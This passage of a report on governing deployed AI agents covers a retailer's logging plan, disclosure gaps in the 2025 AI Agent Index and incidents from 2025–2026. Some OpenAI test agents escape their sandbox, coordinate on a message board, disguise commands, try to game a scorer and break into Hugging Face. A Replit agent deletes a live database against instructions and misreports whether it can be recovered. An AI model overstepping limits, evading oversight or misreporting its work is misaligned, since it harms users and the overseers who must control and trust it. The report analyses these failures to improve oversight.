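| Time, amount, decision, rule and software versions, random case number | In the hash chain | Auditor, engineers, head of customer service | Three years |
| Emails, photos, customer data the agent read, model inputs and outputs, chain of thought | Encrypted outside the chain, with one key per case | The clerk handling a complaint; an engineer or auditor with approval for that case | 90 days for small refunds paid in full; three years for refusals and large refunds |
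| Card number | Not stored; the log contains the payment provider's reference | Nobody at the retailer | Not applicable |
| What the clerk's screen showed | Encrypted with the case | Head of customer service, auditor, the clerk concerned | As long as the case |
| How long the clerk had the request open, and the length of the queue | Separately from the case | Head of customer service, the clerk concerned | Six months, or until a dispute about the decision ends |

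The retailer keeps emailing its hashes to the auditor because the EDPB wants organisations to use a public blockchain only when a purpose requires public access. After the three years, the retailer archives the final hash and deletes that part of the chain, because even entries without names may identify someone.

Before the retailer adopts the plan, an engineer tests it on a fictional customer. She destroys the key, deletes the file and verifies the chain. Then she tries to recover the photo from last week's backup. If she succeeds, the erasure has failed, even if the chain passes verification.

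The head of customer service then records the reasons on one page. She notes that the team rejected keeping everything for three years because that would mean storing thousands of satisfied customers' emails for no good purpose. It also rejected keeping only amounts and dates, because a refused customer could then never find out why. She also records that, under the chosen plan, nobody can rerun the agent on a small refund it paid once 90 days have passed. She accepts this drawback because a clerk checks 200 of those refunds each month while the full records still exist.

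The page also commits the team to reviewing the periods after a year, or sooner if the agent gets a new tool or if more than five complaints in a quarter concern records that the retailer has already deleted.

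## What deployed agents disclose and what the incidents of 2026 show

The retailer keeps its page of reasons internal, as most companies do with decisions about their agents. Outsiders therefore have to rely on what developers publish and what comes out after something goes wrong.

### What developers publish

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. They used AI research tools to find 95 candidates, then kept those that met their criteria. An agent had to do most of a task on its own, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, change things outside the conversation and handle varied work. The public had to be able to use it without programming, and it had to be popular or come from a large or prominent developer. The final list has 12 chat applications, 5 agents that operate a browser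 or a whole device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

For each of the 30 agents, the researchers filled in 45 fields, or 1,350 in all, from public documents, websites and demos. A second person checked every entry. The researchers did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave the developers four weeks to correct mistakes, but received substantive comments on only four agents.

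They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Most of these gaps are in the eight fields on safety, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) are empty. In the other 37 fields, about 8% are empty.

| Principle | What the developer documents | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability | A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Controllability | A sandbox or separate virtual machine | 9 |
| Auditability and explainability | Detailed traces of actions with visible reasoning | 10 |
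| Accountability | Stable identifiers by which websites can recognise the agent | 7 |
| Accountability | Cryptographic signatures on the agent's web requests | 1 |
| All five | A safety report on the agent itself, not only on its model | 4 |
| All five | Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| All five | Testing by a third party | 3 |

The counts measure what a buyer can find out before signing a contract, so an empty field doesn't prove that a control is missing. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something doesn't exist. Four agents that act on their own, including HubSpot's Breeze and IBM's watsonx, have no documented stop option, but a paying customer might find one after logging in. Conversely, a documented stop button may not work when someone presses it.

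By that measure, buyers can learn much more about which controls exist than about whether they work. Developers describe a stop mechanism for 20 of the agents but publish results from their own safety tests for only five.

The retailer would probably build its refund agent on one of the business platforms, which have the highest share of empty safety fields (66%, compared with 44% for chat applications). On some of these platforms, a customer can only stop all its agents at once, so stopping a faulty refund agent would also stop the one that answers delivery questions. HubSpot's platform requires approval of actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for example when a customer record changes, can run in the background without approval. HubSpot also hired an outside firm to try to break into its system, but Staufer and colleagues found neither the method nor the results.

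Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, works by itself once a user has given it a task, and the user can't easily step in before it finishes. The researchers found no safety evaluation of Comet as an agent, and security specialists reported several prompt-injection flaws in it during 2025. Of the 30 agents, 8 had known incidents or reported security concerns. The other 22 aren't necessarily safer, because specialists find more flaws in products they examine more closely.

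Websites and customers often can't tell that they are dealing with an agent. Six agents send traffic that looks like an ordinary person's browser, and 21 have no documented default for telling people that they are AI. Platforms usually leave that disclosure to the business that deploys the agent. EU law requires a retailer to tell its customers that they are dealing with AI, so the retailer can't assume that the platform's default settings comply.

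The Index leaves out specialised agents and those that companies use only internally. Staufer and colleagues consider agents inside the leading AI companies much more opaque than the ones they could study. The best-documented incident of 2026 involved agents of this kind.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, drove most of the attack. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they shared a server that supplied them with software packages.

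The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; around this time an internal team notices the notes and the forbidden access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to the server; a security alert follows, but on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
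| 4–7 July | The server fails; responders discover the takeover, rebuild the server and resume the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents; it informs Hugging Face and begins containment |

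By the end, the agents had downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's computing infrastructure.

#### Three warnings before the break-in

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. This account fits May and June better than July. On 5 July responders took the server offline, and over the next day they closed the gaps they had found. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other, so the company repaired the server and restarted the tests, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

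The decision of 27 June is harder to defend. The responders had already worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. Stopping that one test might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI could have restarted the test later, as it did on 7 July. But it would have forced someone more senior to decide whether to restart. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must be told about such behaviour and who may pause the work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

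OpenAI has also changed the default. Teams that receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff needed a reason to stop. OpenAI says its expanded monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But an alert had reached the responders two weeks before the breach and the test went on, so the new default probably matters more than the earlier warning. The default will be difficult to maintain if most alerts turn out to be false.

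#### Limits, stopping and repair

The agents had no direct internet access, but the package server did, so their isolation depended on that server's security. The retailer could make the same mistake by blocking its agent's network access and then giving the agent a shared reporting tool that can fetch web pages.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to switch off safeguards, because it can't measure how well a model attacks systems if the model refuses to try. But the barriers around the model then had to be stronger than usual, and the research environment had weaker monitoring than OpenAI's products. In preliminary tests after the incident, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in production made its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation. The attack is therefore weak evidence of how often a deployed agent would behave this way.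 The result also means that OpenAI had removed safeguards that mattered a great deal and relied on a sandbox that failed to contain the model.

The tasks also added to the risk. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An agent that can't succeed and isn't allowed to give up has more reason to try something forbidden. The retailer could create similar pressure by telling its agent to close every complaint within an hour. It should let the agent hand a case to a clerk without counting that as a failure.

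OpenAI blocked the evaluation on 20 July. By 23 July it had reports that all work with the affected family of models had ended, but on 29 July it found another version still running. It is now building a tool that can halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or task. A complete register of running agents should make such a tool much more reliable.

Repairs were incomplete as well. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used it to regain administrator access. Starting from a clean copy of the agent wouldn't have prevented this, because the material was stored outside the agent. Hugging Face could replace the stolen credentials, but nobody can undo the copying of private data.

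#### What the records could establish

OpenAI also brought in three outside investigators, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on their six days at OpenAI's premises. They worked with more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' unedited reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

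Records from both OpenAI and Hugging Face link OpenAI's agents to the intrusion. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account. OpenAI's logs alone would have been weaker evidence, because its agents had controlled one of the systems involved.

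It was harder to tell the agents apart. Many of them shared a login to the package server, so the login couldn't be used to identify which agent had done what. The agents chose their own names on the board, and METR at first mistook one of these names for a phase of a project. The investigators didn't learn until their third visit that the name belonged to an agent. If each agent had had a separate identity, they could have looked this up.

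The two reports also seem to conflict over whether agents managed to falsify their records. METR found that agents successfully disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both could be right if the logs kept the text of each command correctly but a different command ran. This is why *Agent Flight Recorder*, the logging design described earlier, records the proposed action and the executed command separately.

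A small fraction of the agents' communication was missing from the data, and the times in METR's charts are reconstructions. The investigators couldn't explain why many agents stopped early on 12 July. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

#### Two explanations of the motive

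METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI describes the attack more or less as an attempt to steal the answers to the agents' tasks, which is also what a list of their actions would suggest. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers, but in their reasoning they assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face.

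The right remedy depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were trying to get the answers, OpenAI should store the answers somewhere safer. If they were trying to get past a check that didn't exist, protecting the answers better wouldn't have helped much, and removing the impossible tasks would have helped more. METR's account is more convincing because it explains why the agents kept going after they had the answers.

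Without the chain of thought, investigators would have had little chance of discovering the mistaken assumption. Before joining the attack, many agents also wrote that it was outside their task. This supports Emmons and colleagues' argument that misconduct over many steps usually leaves signs in the reasoning. But OpenAI had focused its monitoring of reasoning on internal coding, so nobody was reading the relevant text at the time.

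#### Who examined OpenAI's own decisions

The outside investigation covered the agents' conduct but not OpenAI's. It excluded the company's response, its planned remedies and the agents' earlier behaviour in training. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. According to a footnote in METR's report, the period formally began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The account of the 27 June decision therefore comes from OpenAI.

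METR took no payment, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that, apart from cases it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also admits that its judgement during editing was influenced by how the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. At most, METR partly met Bovens's definition of a forum. It could question OpenAI and judge what the agents had done, but it had no mandate to judge the company and no power to impose consequences.

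### A deleted database at Replit

A smaller failure from July 2025 is closer to the retailer's situation because it involved a commercial product and an ordinary customer. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and describing the project publicly. The agent deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no further changes without his permission.

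The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. An agent's statement about whether its mistake is reversible deserves no more trust than its other summaries of its work.

Lemkin's instruction was only a prompt-layer control. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly that such a deletion should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, and that it was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. The separation is the stronger fix because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

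The agent also explained afterwards that it had "panicked", but nobody has shown that anything resembling panic caused the deletion. An engineer could have learned more from counterfactual reruns in a test environment.

### Which requirements held

| Requirement | Attack on Hugging Face | Deletion at Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Controls match the risk (proportionality) | Present but ineffective: OpenAI isolated the agents but switched off other safeguards | Absent: an agent still developing software could change live data |
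| Limits hold (controllability) | Present but ineffective: a shared server gave the agents a way out | Present but ineffective: the ban on changes was only an instruction |
| People can stop the agent in time (controllability) | Present but ineffective: staff let the test continue on 27 June | Absent: nothing held the deletion for approval |
| People can reverse the damage (controllability) | Partly effective: Hugging Face could replace credentials but not recall copied data | Effective: the customer restored the database |
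| Others can reconstruct events (auditability) | Mostly effective: two companies' records matched, but some activity is missing | Unclear: the public record consists mainly of posts and screenshots |
| People can find out why (explainability) | Mostly effective afterwards: the reasoning revealed the plans, though the two reports differ on the motive | Ineffective: the agent gave an account that nobody verified |
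| Someone answers for it (accountability) | Ineffective in June; partly effective later, through disclosure and a limited outside review | Partly effective: the chief executive accepted fault and announced changes |

These ratings are judgements based on accounts from interested parties. OpenAI and Replit had reputations to protect, and Lemkin was an angry customer with a large audience. The two cases are also easier to study than most, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion when OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause, and Lemkin was posting about his project every day. An agent that quietly corrupts a few records at a company with poor logs won't appear in any collection of incidents.

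Incidents can't show how often agents fail. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. These cases rule out a single freak event, but nobody knows how many other cases went uncounted or how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

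Even the figure of 700 attacking agents, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, is a poor guide to how likely an agent is to attack, because the 700 weren't independent failures. They read the same board, shared stolen credentials and gave each other assignments. There might have been only a few isolated attempts without the board, or thousands of attacking agents if it had been larger.

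METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. It also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, and to have access to the models involved and their training data. For the Hugging Face attack, the review would also need to cover the decision to let the test continue on 27 June.
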